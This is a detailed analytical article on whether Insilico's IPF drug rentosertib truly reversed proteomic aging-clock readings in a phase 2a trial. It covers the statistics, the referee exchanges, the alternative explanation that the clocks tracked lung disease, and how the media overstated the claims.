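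The six clocks are less independent than Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, suggests. The Next Web quotes him as saying that they came from six independent groups and shared neither features nor training data. OrganAge supplied two of the six, so they came from at most five groups. At least five were trained on data from UK Biobank participants, many of whom must have been the same people. The clocks also share some inputs, including LTBP2, a protein linked to fibrosis that influences all six, as The Rundown points out. Agreement between the clocks makes it less likely that a quirk in one model produced the result, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between six unrelated tests would be.

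### Readings at weeks 2, 4 and 12

The clocks estimated these patients' ages poorly even before treatment. One referee cited root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight, of 5.4 to 16.2 years against calendar age, and singled out Insilico's clock as especially inaccurate. Even the lowest figure is about twice the 2.8 years typical of ProtAge in the UK Biobank. Changes in a patient's estimated age could still be informative, because a constant error cancels out when one of the patient's estimates is subtracted from another.

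The most widely quoted numbers come from week 4, when the age estimates from the four chronological clocks had fallen by 2.71 to 3.46 years in patients taking 60 mg once daily, while neither mortality clock had changed significantly. The Next Web gives this range for 30 mg twice daily, but Öz, TechSpot and The Rundown all give it for 60 mg once daily. The 60 mg attribution also fits Zhavoronkov's remark to the referees that the mortality clocks did not detect an effect in that group. The regimen of 30 mg twice daily stood out because more of the clocks agreed.

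| Group | Readings at week 4 | Significant comparisons over all three time points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg twice daily | Five of the six clocks registered a fall | 9 of 18 |
| 60 mg once daily | Chronological clocks fell by 2.71 to 3.46 years; mortality clocks showed no significant change | 7 of 18 |
| 30 mg once daily | Weakest agreement among the clocks | 5 of 18 |
| Placebo | Little change, with slight rises on some clocks | Not applicable |

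Most press accounts describe the years as reductions in biological age, but Actu Alt Plus' *Rentosertib et âge biologique* (2026), a French fact-check, describes them as the distance below patients' real ages. A 67-year-old whose reading fell from 75 to 72 has had a three-year reduction but still appears five years older than they are. "Reduction" is probably right, because the referees and Zhavoronkov discuss changes in biological age. A reading below someone's real age isn't remarkable in itself, either. Kuo and colleagues reported that in the UK Biobank data used to train PAC, the average proteomic age was 3.4 years below the average calendar age.

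These reductions also don't justify an estimate of longer survival. Each additional year of PAC age corresponds to a death rate about 10% higher, but PAC was one of the two clocks that did not change significantly on 60 mg once daily. The case for a survival benefit is slightly stronger for 30 mg twice daily, because at least one of the five clocks that showed reductions must be a mortality clock.

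In its summary, Insilico reported an effect of roughly three to four years, and up to six on certain clocks. Exploratory clocks for individual organs gave much larger figures, and the researchers did not choose one number as the drug's overall effect. With groups this small, any single number is very uncertain. For example, if changes in a person's reading over four weeks had a standard deviation of three years, the average change in a group of 11 would have a standard error of 3 ÷ √11, or 0.9 years, and the difference between two such groups would have a standard error of about 1.3 years. A measured difference of three years would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5.5 years. Insilico's range also comes from the week with the strongest results, and choosing that week tends to exaggerate the effect.

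By week 12, fewer comparisons were significant. Öz describes a plateau after week 4, but the *Peer Review File* describes a partial return towards the starting values on many clocks. One referee asked whether a drug that truly changed aging should have a lasting or growing effect, and suggested that noise or dropouts might explain the peak. Dropouts are unlikely to explain it, because everyone in the analysis had completed the trial. Noise is harder to rule out, because there were only three samples after treatment started and none between weeks 4 and 12.

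Zhavoronkov offered another explanation. He thinks the drug's effect persisted, but the clocks handled it poorly because they were trained on slow changes over a lifetime and this one was rapid. When the team compared individual proteins week by week, only 5 to 9% of the changes were significant early on and gone by week 12. Most either lasted or appeared later. His explanation is possible, but it weakens the case for the clocks, because if they can be wrong about a lasting effect at week 12, they could also have been wrong about a short-term one at week 4.

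A referee also asked whether the patients' cells showed signs of stress. The team could test only one relevant set of proteins, those involved in the response to chemical stress. In patients taking 30 mg twice daily, these proteins had shifted upwards significantly by week 12 (q = 0.019, a p-value corrected for multiple testing). They did not change significantly in patients taking 60 mg once daily. Zhavoronkov called the results inconclusive and left them out of the main text. One positive result is weak evidence of harm, but it occurred on the regimen with the most consistent clock readings, so future trials should look for it again.

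Actu Alt Plus reports that 326 blood proteins, 11.5% of the panel, changed significantly during treatment with rentosertib, compared with two on placebo. Real changes were easier to detect on the drug because at least 31 patients took it and at most 11 took placebo. But a gap this wide is hard to explain by group size alone, and a drug that inhibits several kinases would very likely change some blood proteins.

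To find these changes, the researchers used a linear mixed-effects model, which lets each patient have their own starting level:

protein level = patient's starting level + a × time + b × time (if on the drug) + other terms + noise

Here *a* is the drift that would occur without the drug, and *b* is the additional change per week on the drug. If *b* is reliably different from zero, the drug probably affected the protein. The formula assumes a straight line, which poorly describes an effect that peaks at week 4. At a referee's suggestion, the team added the comparison that treats each time point separately.

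### Twenty-one of 54 comparisons

Six clocks, three regimens and three time points after the start of treatment give 54 comparisons (6 × 3 × 3). At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a drug with no effect would produce an average of 2.7 significant results by chance (54 × 0.05).

The team dealt with this by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of "significant" results that are false. It set the limit at 0.10. The standard procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

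p-value at rank k ≤ (k ÷ 54) × 0.10

That result and all those ranked above it count as significant. Twenty-one comparisons passed. If the team ranked all 54 together, the 21st p-value must have been no higher than about 0.039, and we would expect about two of the 21 to be false positives. A limit of 0.10 is common in exploratory work, but a stricter limit of 0.05 might have left fewer significant results.

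One referee also pointed out that the 54 comparisons were not independent, because the clocks share proteins and the same patients appear at every time point. If a few patients on the drug happened to have low readings, those readings would show up on several clocks at once and produce a cluster of false positives. The referee asked how many significant results to expect by chance, given this overlap.

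The team answered with a permutation test. They repeatedly shuffled the treatment labels among the patients, so that someone who took 60 mg once daily might be counted as taking placebo, and reran the comparisons. Each patient's readings stayed together, which preserved the overlap between clocks. The shuffled data had an average of 0.15 significant comparisons per shuffle, while the real data had 21. The average is far below 2.7 because the false-discovery procedure rejects most chance results, so a typical shuffle had none.

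The shuffles averaged 0.15 significant comparisons each, so at most about one in 140 can have matched the 21 in the real data (0.15 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.007). If one in 100 had done so, those shuffles alone would have raised the average to 0.21. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

The test can't show which of the 21 results are real, how large the effects are, or why the proteins changed. A drug that improved the lungs without affecting aging could pass just as easily. The test also can't reveal a bias caused by the 29 missing patients, because it only rearranges the 42 who were included.

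The differences between regimens are much less certain than the overall result. The gap between nine significant comparisons on 30 mg twice daily and seven on 60 mg once daily may reflect only one or two unusual patients, since each patient contributes to all 18 comparisons for their group. The counts also measure how consistent the readings were, not how far they fell. After a referee objected that the effects did not rise with the dose, Zhavoronkov agreed to call them "regimen-dependent". He suggested that two smaller doses a day might work better because they keep blood levels steadier; a single 60 mg dose produces peak levels two to three times those of either 30 mg regimen. But the researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, and another referee thought noise could explain the pattern equally well.

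### Body mass, sex and side effects

The first draft did not adjust for sex or body weight. Zhavoronkov initially told the referees that the deposited data included only lung function, protein levels and age. The team later got permission to report more about the patients. When it reran its protein models with sex and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) included, the results were much the same.

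The researchers also tested whether the fall in biological age depended on a patient's BMI at the start, since everyone on a given regimen took the same dose regardless of size. They ran 54 correlations, and three had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about 2.7. None survived correction for multiple testing. However, in a group of 11, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to reach p < 0.05, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect of body size. Zhavoronkov took the results as confirmation that BMI made no substantive difference, which is a stronger conclusion than they support.

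Side effects could have distorted the clocks' readings because illness and inflammation change many blood proteins. Six of the 42 patients, including two on placebo, had adverse events of grade 3 or higher, which generally means severe. When the team removed all six, the pattern of significant comparisons and the permutation test result both persisted. So severe side effects among the patients who finished don't explain the result. The check can't cover patients who stopped treatment because of side effects and never entered the analysis.

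None of the checks that Zhavoronkov described to the referees adjusted for the severity of patients' lung disease or for their use of nintedanib or pirfenidone. About half of the patients in the full trial were taking one of these drugs. If that share differed between the groups of nine and 11, the difference could have affected how the patients' proteins changed over 12 weeks.

### Comparison with aging in the UK Biobank

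The researchers also compared the drug's effects with normal aging without using a clock. They used the 55,319 UK Biobank profiles to work out whether each protein tends to rise or fall with age, then checked whether rentosertib moved it in the opposite direction. On 30 mg twice daily, the drug's changes tended to oppose the normal pattern, a correlation Zhavoronkov described as weak but statistically significant.

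This comparison is only partly independent of the clock results, though he considers it separate evidence because it doesn't depend on which proteins the clocks use. Most of the clocks were trained on UK Biobank data to recognize how proteins change with age, so a drug that lowers their readings will also tend to oppose the UK Biobank pattern. One referee also noted that UK Biobank participants are generally healthy, while IPF disturbs proteins throughout the body.

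The placebo result is also hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that the placebo group followed a normal aging trajectory, but 12 weeks of normal aging would be almost impossible to detect in about ten people. If the change was real, worsening lung disease is a more likely cause.

### What other researchers can check

Insilico deposited the protein data with the China National Center for Bioinformation and released its software, proteoclock, which runs all the clocks through a common interface. Other researchers can apply a stricter threshold, try newer clocks or test how much the result depends on particular proteins. For example, they could hold LTBP2 at each patient's starting level and recalculate the ages. If most of the age reduction disappeared, that one fibrosis protein would explain much of the agreement between the clocks.

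The team could not make some of the measurements needed to answer the referees' questions. The referees asked for the main protein changes to be confirmed with ELISA, a standard antibody test for individual proteins, but the trial protocol didn't permit further experiments on the samples. The Olink panel does not measure TNIK, the protein rentosertib targets, so the data can't directly show that the drug blocked it in these patients. The team also has no matching DNA methylation data, so it can't compare its results with those from the clocks used in most other trials. Insilico would need new blood samples, and therefore a new trial, to fill these gaps.

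## Whether the clocks detected slower aging or a treated lung disease

Insilico first submitted its clock analysis to *Nature*, whose referees doubted that the results had much to do with aging. *Nature Biotechnology* then reviewed it further and published most of the correspondence between the referees and Zhavoronkov. The label-shuffling test made chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but it couldn't show whether rentosertib had slowed aging or had treated a disease that makes blood look old. The journal's Reviewer 3 called this "the central problem with the study" and thought a drug that treated IPF without affecting aging could have produced all the findings.

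### How treating IPF can lower a clock reading

IPF affects a large share of the proteins in blood. *Peripheral blood proteomic profiling of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis biomarkers* compared 300 patients with 100 people who had no known lung disease, and found that the levels of 551 out of 1,305 proteins differed between the groups. Most of the differences were small, and only 47 proteins differed by a factor of more than 1.5.

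Some of the larger differences involve proteins that clocks rely on. GDF15, which cells release under stress, is one of the 20 proteins that together give ProtAge 95% of its accuracy, according to Argentieri and colleagues. In *GDF15 is an epithelial-derived biomarker of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, GDF15 averaged 1,918 picograms per millilitre in one group of patients and 420 in people without the disease. Levels were about 3.5 times those of controls in a second group of patients and about twice those of controls in a third.

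To see how this could affect a trial, suppose a clock uses three proteins and gives a healthy 67-year-old a reading of 67. Each doubling of GDF15 adds 2 years, each doubling of a protein from scar tissue adds 3, and each doubling of a kidney protein that IPF does not affect adds 4. The weights and the scar-tissue figures are hypothetical, but the rise in GDF15 from 420 to 1,918, or 2.19 doublings, is real. Suppose the drug then reverses half of each rise, counted in doublings, and has no effect on the kidneys.

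| Protein | Years per doubling | Doublings due to IPF | Years added by IPF | Years still added after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDF15 | 2 | 2.19 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Scar-tissue protein | 3 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Kidney protein | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7.4 | 3.7 |

The patient's reading falls by 3.7 years after treatment, from 74.4 to 70.7, though only the lungs have improved. A drug that did not affect the lungs but lowered the kidney protein by 0.92 doublings would produce the same fall (4 × 0.92 ≈ 3.7). The individual protein levels would differ between the two cases. Researchers could therefore retrain the clocks on UK Biobank data, leaving out the proteins that IPF disturbs, and apply the retrained clocks to the data Insilico has released. If the readings still fell, lung repair would be a less likely explanation, although rentosertib inhibits several kinases and might change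 the remaining proteins for some other reason.

A *Nature* referee had raised the possibility that the clocks detected a treated lung disease, naming COL1A1 and MMP-7 as disease markers that the clocks might include. *Predicting and Treating Pulmonary Fibrosis with Proteomic Biomarker Investigations* describes MMP-7 as one of the most robust blood markers of IPF, and mice without it resist scarring from bleomycin. Zhavoronkov acknowledged that some fibrosis markers, such as PDGFB, are extremely important to the clocks.

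The objection is strongest for Insilico's own clock. Galkin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven toolset for IPF and aging research*, describe a neural network with extra components for four processes that matter in IPF: TGF-β signaling, oxidative stress, inflammation and matrix remodeling. They accepted less accurate age predictions to capture more of the biology of fibrosis. The clock gave older readings for patients with severe COVID-19, which they took as a sign that it was relevant to fibrotic disease. But if scarring raises the reading, treating the scarring should lower it. Galkin and colleagues also planned to validate the clock in IPF with rentosertib's phase 2 trial, but the same trial can't both validate the clock and provide clock-based evidence about the drug.

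Data on the ProtAge clock provide some evidence against the lung-disease explanation. Argentieri and colleagues found that among UK Biobank participants aged 51 to 65, those with four or more of 26 diseases had an age gap only 0.8 years higher than those with none. The reported falls on rentosertib are several times larger, so illness in general may not raise this clock enough to explain them. The comparison is loose, though, because the disease count included diagnoses made years after the blood sample, and osteoarthritis counted as much as lung cancer.

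### The weak correlation with lung function

Zhavoronkov's main reply was that changes in FVC correlated only weakly with changes in clock age. If healthier lungs had caused the younger readings, clock age should have fallen most in the patients whose FVC improved most.

Reviewer 3 answered that FVC is an incomplete measure of health. A patient's inflammation or metabolism could improve while FVC stayed the same, and either change could lower a clock reading. For example, in all three groups of IPF patients, higher GDF15 levels were associated with poorer gas transfer from the lungs to the blood, but the association with FVC was only a trend, and only in two of the groups. A drug could therefore improve the lungs in a way that lowered GDF15 but hardly changed FVC.

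Measurement error weakens the argument further. When two measurements are noisy, the correlation between them comes out lower than the true one:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation between patients that is real rather than measurement error. If it is 0.4 for a 12-week change in FVC and 0.5 for a change in clock age, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.36 (0.8 × √0.2). With 42 patients, chance could put the observed correlation anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.60, so a weak result could still reflect a strong connection. These reliabilities are guesses, but FVC is noisy. In a 12-week trial of another IPF drug, the researchers repeated their analysis without extreme FVC readings because results vary from visit to visit, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Oral therapy GRI-0621 boosts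 lung function, repairs tissue in IPF*.

Some individual proteins did change along with lung function in rentosertib's trial. Besides COL1A1 and IL-10, BiopharmaTrend lists MMP10 and FAP, two more scarring-related proteins, among those whose changes correlated with FVC gains. In 2025 Insilico Medicine presented the trial's biomarker results as support for the drug's mechanism in IPF, so it had already used blood proteins from this trial as evidence that the drug was treating the lungs.

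The data Zhavoronkov described to the referees include only one measure of disease, FVC. His reply would have been stronger with several, such as gas transfer, lung scans and walking distance. If clock readings fell just as far in patients who improved on none of these, it would be less likely that the clocks were detecting a treated lung disease.

### The withdrawn overlap analysis

The team also compared lists of proteins to try to show that rentosertib acted on aging. The proteins the drug changed overlapped much more with the proteins the clocks use than with known markers of fibrosis.

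The difference in list length could explain much of this. A drug that changed 11.5% of the panel at random would change about 23 of ProtAge's 204 proteins, but only two or three on a list of 20 fibrosis markers. Zhavoronkov acknowledged that the number of shared proteins wasn't enough to prove an effect on aging.

Reviewer 3 found a more basic fault: the argument was circular. A clock's reading can fall only if some of its proteins change, so once the readings had fallen, the overlap added no evidence about whether slower aging or better health had changed the proteins. Zhavoronkov agreed and removed the analysis, which settles the objection but leaves the claim with less support.

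He kept the comparison with protein changes in the UK Biobank, but that comparison has a related weakness. If IPF changes many proteins in the same direction as age does, a drug that treats IPF will reverse those changes, and the result will again look like reversed aging.

Other analyses of the proteins also fit both explanations. The team grouped the changed proteins by their known interactions. On both 30 mg twice daily and 60 mg once daily, the largest groups involved matrix remodeling and immunity, which Zhavoronkov took as confirmation that the method detected the drug's effect on fibrosis. Groups involved in metabolism, including the handling of cholesterol and the antioxidant glutathione, appeared only on 30 mg twice daily. These metabolic changes are the better candidates for an effect beyond scarring, but the analysis included at most 11 patients per arm, so they need to be replicated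 in another trial.

The evidence on senescent cells had a similar problem. The team used SenMayo, a list of senescence genes, to interpret the blood proteins. A *Nature* referee objected that the list came from bone biopsies and that nobody had validated it for serum. Zhavoronkov added other lists, which Reviewer 3 accepted as a pragmatic solution. Even so, senescent cells secrete many of the same inflammatory signals as diseased lungs, so lower levels of those signals don't show which source the drug affected.

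### What approved IPF drugs do to aging clocks

A more direct test would be to run the six clocks on patients taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. Both drugs treat IPF, and neither has an established effect on aging. If they also lowered the clocks' age estimates by three years, rentosertib's result would look like an ordinary effect of treating the disease.

Zhavoronkov said the team had looked for suitable data and found none. One study of pirfenidone had analyzed lung tissue by a different method, one of nintedanib had used stomach cancer cells, and a third had used a much smaller Olink panel. *Distal Lung Microenvironment Triggers Release of Mediators Recognized as Potential Systemic Biomarkers* gives some reason to expect an effect, because it linked several blood proteins, including IL-6 and VEGFA, to patients' response to antifibrotic treatment.

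The closest evidence comes from methylation clocks. In *Telomere integrity, epigenetic aging, and genetic burden shape biological aging trajectories*, Campisi, Cannella and colleagues (2026) took blood from IPF patients before treatment and again after about ten months on one of the two drugs. In the 27 patients with enough DNA for every test, none of seven clocks showed a significant change in the gap between estimated and real age. In a larger set of 31 patients, a simple test of five DNA sites estimated their age at 9.55 years below their real age at the start and 10.45 years below it at follow-up. That 0.9-year difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). The average age estimate was 60.42 both times, so the gap widened only because the patients had grown older.

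This suggests that treating IPF doesn't automatically make blood look younger, which slightly supports Insilico's case. However, the patients' lungs had kept getting worse, with FVC falling by about three percentage points of the value expected for a healthy person. The drugs had at best slowed the decline, so the clocks had no improvement to detect. The study also had no untreated group, and it used methylation clocks, mostly older ones that respond inconsistently to treatment.

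A better comparison would use the same Olink panel, measured at the same weeks as in rentosertib's trial, in patients starting nintedanib or pirfenidone. It would not need an experimental drug or healthy volunteers, and these are probably the easiest of the missing data to collect.

### Whether IPF is itself a form of aging

The distinction between treating IPF and slowing aging would matter less if IPF were simply accelerated aging. Zhavoronkov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that practically all the hallmarks of aging contribute to the disease. On that view, a drug that reversed IPF would reverse aging, at least in the lungs.

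In other work from Insilico, however, Galkin and colleagues concluded that IPF is "a dysregulation rather than mere acceleration" of normal aging. They had a generative AI model list the genes that change in IPF and the genes that change as lungs age. The lists had 96 and 93 genes, with only 15 in common, and about half of the shared genes changed in opposite directions. These changes were the model's predictions, not measurements from patients, and some look doubtful. For example, the model predicted that the gene for COL1A1 would be less active in IPF, although that collagen is often elevated in fibrosis. Still, if the conclusion is right, a drug could correct much of what goes wrong in IPF without affecting normal aging.

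Zhavoronkov and colleagues proposed testing whether a drug works better in diseases that overlap more with aging. A drug that does is more likely to act on aging itself. Rentosertib would need trials in several diseases, preferably including some with little fibrosis. Otherwise, the results might only show that it works best in diseases with the most fibrosis.

### The fading by week 12

Zhavoronkov first cited the TRIIM trial to explain why many of the readings had partly returned to their starting values by week 12. TRIIM tried to rejuvenate the thymus, an immune organ, and its clock results also changed direction during prolonged treatment. Reviewer 3 was unconvinced. TRIIM had enrolled healthy men and had its own critics, and a similar pattern in another trial doesn't explain why the readings reversed in this one.

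Zhavoronkov later blamed the clocks for the fading effect, because few of the protein changes had faded along with the readings. But clocks weight some proteins more heavily than others. Since 20 proteins account for most of ProtAge's accuracy, a few influential ones returning to normal could raise the reading while hundreds of others stayed changed. The team identified the proteins most responsible for the readings, which is more useful than the overall count of changed proteins. If they are mainly inflammatory, for example, the fading could reflect a brief anti-inflammatory effect.

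The fading also counts against the simplest version of the lung explanation, in which the clocks were tracking scarring. If they had been, the readings should have stayed low, because FVC on 60 mg once daily was higher at week 12 than at the start. A *Nature* referee pointed out that the clock results did not match this benefit. An early drop in inflammation fits the timing better, as does a direct effect of the drug on certain proteins that the body later compensates for, and neither would require slower aging.

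In reply to the referees, the team also said that continued treatment might have adverse effects, and suggested testing intermittent doses. That would be premature without knowing what the week 4 result means. Samples from week 8, from six months and from after patients stop the drug would be more informative, and are needed to resolve this objection, because they could show whether the effect is steady or temporary.

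### Why the best regimen for the lungs was not the best on the clocks

Patients on 60 mg once daily had the largest gain in FVC, but the clocks agreed most often for patients on 30 mg twice daily. In early drafts, Insilico took this difference as evidence that rentosertib had separate effects on fibrosis and aging.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the regimen with the best lung result did not have the best clock result, as it should have if the clocks had measured only lung function. The clock results also fit the total daily dose, since both regimens that supplied 60 mg a day did better than 30 mg once daily.

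But noise could easily produce the mismatch. If the two 60 mg regimens work equally well and the errors in FVC and clock readings are unrelated, each regimen has an even chance of doing better on either measure, so the two measures will favor different regimens half the time. Small IPF trials are noisy enough to make this a serious possibility. In a 12-week trial of another drug, TTI-101, FVC improved in 41% of patients on placebo, much the same as on the drug, according to ConsultantLive. In the GRI-0621 trial, FVC declined in 80% of the placebo group.

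Zhavoronkov suggested that the higher peaks in drug level on 60 mg once daily might saturate TNIK and affect other kinases. When a referee asked for these patients' blood levels of the drug, Zhavoronkov cited only averages from the published trial reports, which can't show whether patients with steadier levels had younger readings. He now presents the difference as an observation about biomarkers, not as evidence of two mechanisms, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

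### The corrected patient criteria

The team gave two accounts of how patients entered the analysis. Zhavoronkov first told the referees that the 42 patients had agreed to the measurements, finished the trial without severe side effects that forced them to stop, and had complete protein data at every visit. He said the trial protocol had set these rules in advance. Reviewer 3 worried that leaving out people who reacted badly to the drug would make it look better. Zhavoronkov's second account omitted the conditions about side effects and complete data, and did not repeat the claim about the protocol.

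The analysis had included six patients with severe side effects all along, so the correction resolves the concern about people who stayed in the trial, but not about those who left. The Next Web reports that seven patients, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, stopped because of liver toxicity. Liver damage changes blood proteins, so their readings could have been quite different.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing patients could matter. In a hypothetical group of 18 patients, 11 were analyzed and their readings fell by an average of three years. If the other seven had no change, the average fall for all 18 would be 1.8 years. If the seven had instead risen by two years, it would be 1.1 years. Insilico could narrow this range by comparing the 29 missing patients with the other 42 at the start of the trial, and by analyzing any early samples from people who later dropped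 out, if they consented.

Zhavoronkov also defended the study's size by pointing to a review of 22 rapamycin trials, in which the median trial had 38 participants and lasted 82 days. Rentosertib's analysis is therefore typical for the field, but that is a weak defense because the field's trials are often too small to give clear answers.

### How much the agreement between clocks adds

The label-shuffling test was a good answer to Reviewer 3's statistical worry about overlapping clocks, but it doesn't make the clocks independent sources of evidence about aging.

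A standard formula for averaging equally correlated measurements shows how quickly the value of extra clocks declines:

effective number of clocks = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

In the European study by Robinson and colleagues, age gaps on different proteomic clocks had correlations of 0.35 to 0.63. If changes on the six clocks are similarly correlated, the six together provide as much evidence as 1.4 to 2.2 uncorrelated clocks. The true figure could be higher or lower because the calculation requires correlations between changes within patients, which may differ from correlations between people.

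Adding more clocks of the same kind wouldn't remove a bias they share. If IPF raises LTBP2 and GDF15, and high levels of these proteins raise the age estimates of several clocks, those estimates will all fall when the disease improves. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, reasonably finds the agreement more interesting than one favorable result but considers the cause unresolved. A methylation clock or a set of physical tests would be a better check than a seventh clock built from the same proteins.

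### Whether a useful biomarker has to be causal

One of *Nature*'s referees objected that there was little evidence that the proteins in these clocks cause aging rather than just change alongside it. Reviewer 5 thought that requiring causality "sets too high a bar", and that a biomarker can be useful if it is reproducible, technically robust and predictive of meaningful outcomes in different settings. The editors set the causality requirement aside, and Zhavoronkov stopped claiming that the clocks capture the causes of aging.

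Reviewer 5 is right that a marker need not cause harm itself. Doctors use HbA1c, a measure of sugar attached to hemoglobin, to judge diabetes treatment because it tracks blood sugar over several months. Researchers have tested how lowering HbA1c relates to complications of diabetes, but nobody has done the equivalent work for aging clocks.

The paper now acknowledges that the clocks may pick up both harmful changes and the body's attempts to compensate for them. A drug that suppressed a protective response could therefore make someone look younger on a clock but leave them worse off. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* notes that any clock may overestimate or underestimate a given treatment's effect, and that nobody can know which in advance. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* recommends that trials measure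 outcomes such as frailty, physical and cognitive function, and survival without disability alongside molecular markers. Researchers could then find out whether a younger reading was good for patients without first establishing what every protein does.

### From age reversal to a "blueprint"

The paper's main claim changed considerably during review. An earlier version was titled *Proteomic Clock Analysis of Rentosertib Clinical Trial Data Shows Attenuation of Aging Signatures*. In his reply to the *Nature* referees, Zhavoronkov called it the first demonstration that a drug designed around the hallmarks of aging had geroprotective effects in humans. He later told *Nature Biotechnology* that the team had recast the paper "from a report on clinical age reversal" into a template for clinical trials. The paper's central achievement was now a "blueprint" for adding aging clocks to trials of drugs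 for specific diseases.

Besides changing the title, the team replaced a diagram of how TNIK works with one of the proposed research process, and removed or softened claims that rentosertib had rejuvenated patients or suppressed senescence in them. The paper now says that its small sample, short duration and reliance on computational methods limit any conclusion about whether the drug is a geroprotector. Zhavoronkov also accepted that a definite claim would require studies in people without IPF.

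All the referees whose final comments appear in the published file were satisfied. Reviewer 3 judged the paper technically sound and wrote that the team had addressed the concerns "mainly by backtracking on their claims". Dropping claims that the evidence can't support is a fair way to answer objections to a paper. But it doesn't settle whether the clocks detected slower aging or a treated lung disease, and anyone who cites the paper as proof of age reversal is relying on a claim the team withdrew.

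The more modest claim is largely justified. The study showed that researchers can collect the samples, run several clocks and release the data without a separate aging trial. As a blueprint, though, it lacks a way to tell an effect on aging from an effect on the disease. In a future trial, researchers could compare the new drug with an approved one that helps the same organ, choose the clocks before anyone sees the results, and keep sampling patients who stop treatment. They would also need permission to use stored blood for follow-up tests.

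## September to December 2026: how the company, researchers and investors responded

Insilico resumed talking about age reversal on September 7, 2026, the day *Nature Biotechnology* published the paper. Its press release said that rentosertib "Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal". The paper's title claims only that using aging clocks in a phase 2a trial "supports simultaneous geroprotective assessment", meaning that researchers can look for effects on aging while testing a drug for a disease.

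Some journalists kept more of the caution than others. Byoviral's *Early Data Indicates an A.I.-Generated Drug Could Slow Aging* (2026) collects the headlines. Bloomberg wrote that the drug "Reverses Aging Markers" and attributed the claim to the company, which is accurate. News-Medical dropped "potential" and wrote that the drug "reverses biological age". Fox News published Rudy (2026), *Drug developed for lung disease may slow biological aging in surprising 'bonus'*. In a second headline, written for search engines, it promised slower aging "by 3-4 years".

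That second headline confuses the level of biological age with the pace of aging. If a patient's reading falls from 75 to 72 and then rises by one year every year, the drug has lowered the level once without changing the pace. A drug that halved the pace would make the reading rise by six months every year. Normal aging adds 0.23 years over 12 weeks, so halving the pace would change a reading by about 0.12 years. That is far too little to detect in groups of nine to 11 people, so the trial could only have detected a change in level.

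### Three years, six years and everyone's life

Insilico's figure of three to four years describes the result at week 4, which O'Sullivan calls the "peak effect". Even at that point, no chronological clock showed a drop of as much as four years on 60 mg once daily. Vincent (2026), in *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'*, gives the result as roughly three years "on average", although the researchers had chosen not to give an overall figure.

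The six-year figure is even less reliable because it is the largest of 54 comparisons. Suppose the drug lowered every reading by three years and each comparison had a standard error of 1.3 years, as in the earlier rough calculation for groups of 11. If the errors were independent, the largest result would overshoot by about three years on average (2.3 × 1.3 ≈ 3.0), giving a fall of about six years. The overshoot would be smaller because the real comparisons overlap, but one would still expect a three-year effect in small groups to produce a fall of roughly six years somewhere in the results.

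In a statement quoted by The Next Web, Zhavoronkov said that adding three years to everyone's life would give back more lifetimes than "humanity lost in all the wars ever fought" and save trillions of dollars. Three years for each of about 8.2 billion people is roughly 25 billion years, or about 340 million lifetimes of 73 years. Estimates of deaths in all wars range from about 150 million to a billion, so his comparison may or may not be correct.

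The larger problem with his conditional claim is that the trial measured years on a clock rather than lifespan. Robinson and colleagues found that one year on their combined clock corresponded to about six months of life. At that rate, a three-year fall would be worth 18 months, but only if it lasted and if lowering a reading makes people live longer, which nobody has shown.

He was much more careful in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. When Negrin Ochoa (2026), in *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, raised the idea that AI had put doubled lifespans within reach, he called it "absolute nonsense". He thought that, in the most optimistic case, drugs might turn back a person's biological clock in the next decade or so. He called the six-year reading "very promising" but said that proving rentosertib is anti-aging would take ten years and depend on the drug being approved.

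He also told Negrin Ochoa that no drug has been clinically proven to extend life. That is defensible for healthy people but isn't true for patients, since statins reduced deaths from any cause in large randomized trials.

A day later, Feng Ren, Insilico's other chief executive and its head of research, made a bolder claim at a business forum in Macau: "We might have a chance to stop biological aging." The publicity therefore included several claims that would need quite different evidence.

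| Claim | Evidence it would need | What the 12-week trial had |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers readings on aging clocks | Lower readings than on placebo | Yes, most clearly at week 4 |
| It reverses aging | Lasting improvement in several organs, beyond what treating IPF explains | Readings that partly rebounded by week 12, all from IPF patients |
| It slows or stops aging | Health that declines more slowly, or not at all, over years | Nothing |
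| It adds three years to life | Fewer deaths than in a comparison group | Nothing |

### What scientists and doctors made of it

Among prominent scientists, Michael Levitt reacted most favorably. He told reporters that the agreement between the clocks convinced him, rather than the size of the effect. He was right to put little weight on the size, because the groups were too small to estimate it precisely. But agreement on the direction of an effect is more likely to occur by chance than one might expect.

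If the drug did nothing and the six clocks were independent, all six would fall relative to placebo one time in 64. If the changes on every pair of clocks had a correlation of 0.5, in the middle of the range Robinson and colleagues found for age gaps, all six would fall one time in seven. For normally distributed changes with that correlation, the chance that all *n* clocks fall is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The label-shuffling test accounts for the correlation between clocks, so it is much better evidence against chance than the shared direction.

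Levitt isn't a detached outsider, though that doesn't make him wrong. He co-wrote a 2023 paper with Zhavoronkov and Ren on a liver cancer target for which Insilico had designed a molecule. He accepted that healthier lungs could be influencing the readings. According to Ticong (2026), in *An AI-Generated Drug Was Built for Lung Disease*, he said an experiment in healthy volunteers was "the one I want to see next".

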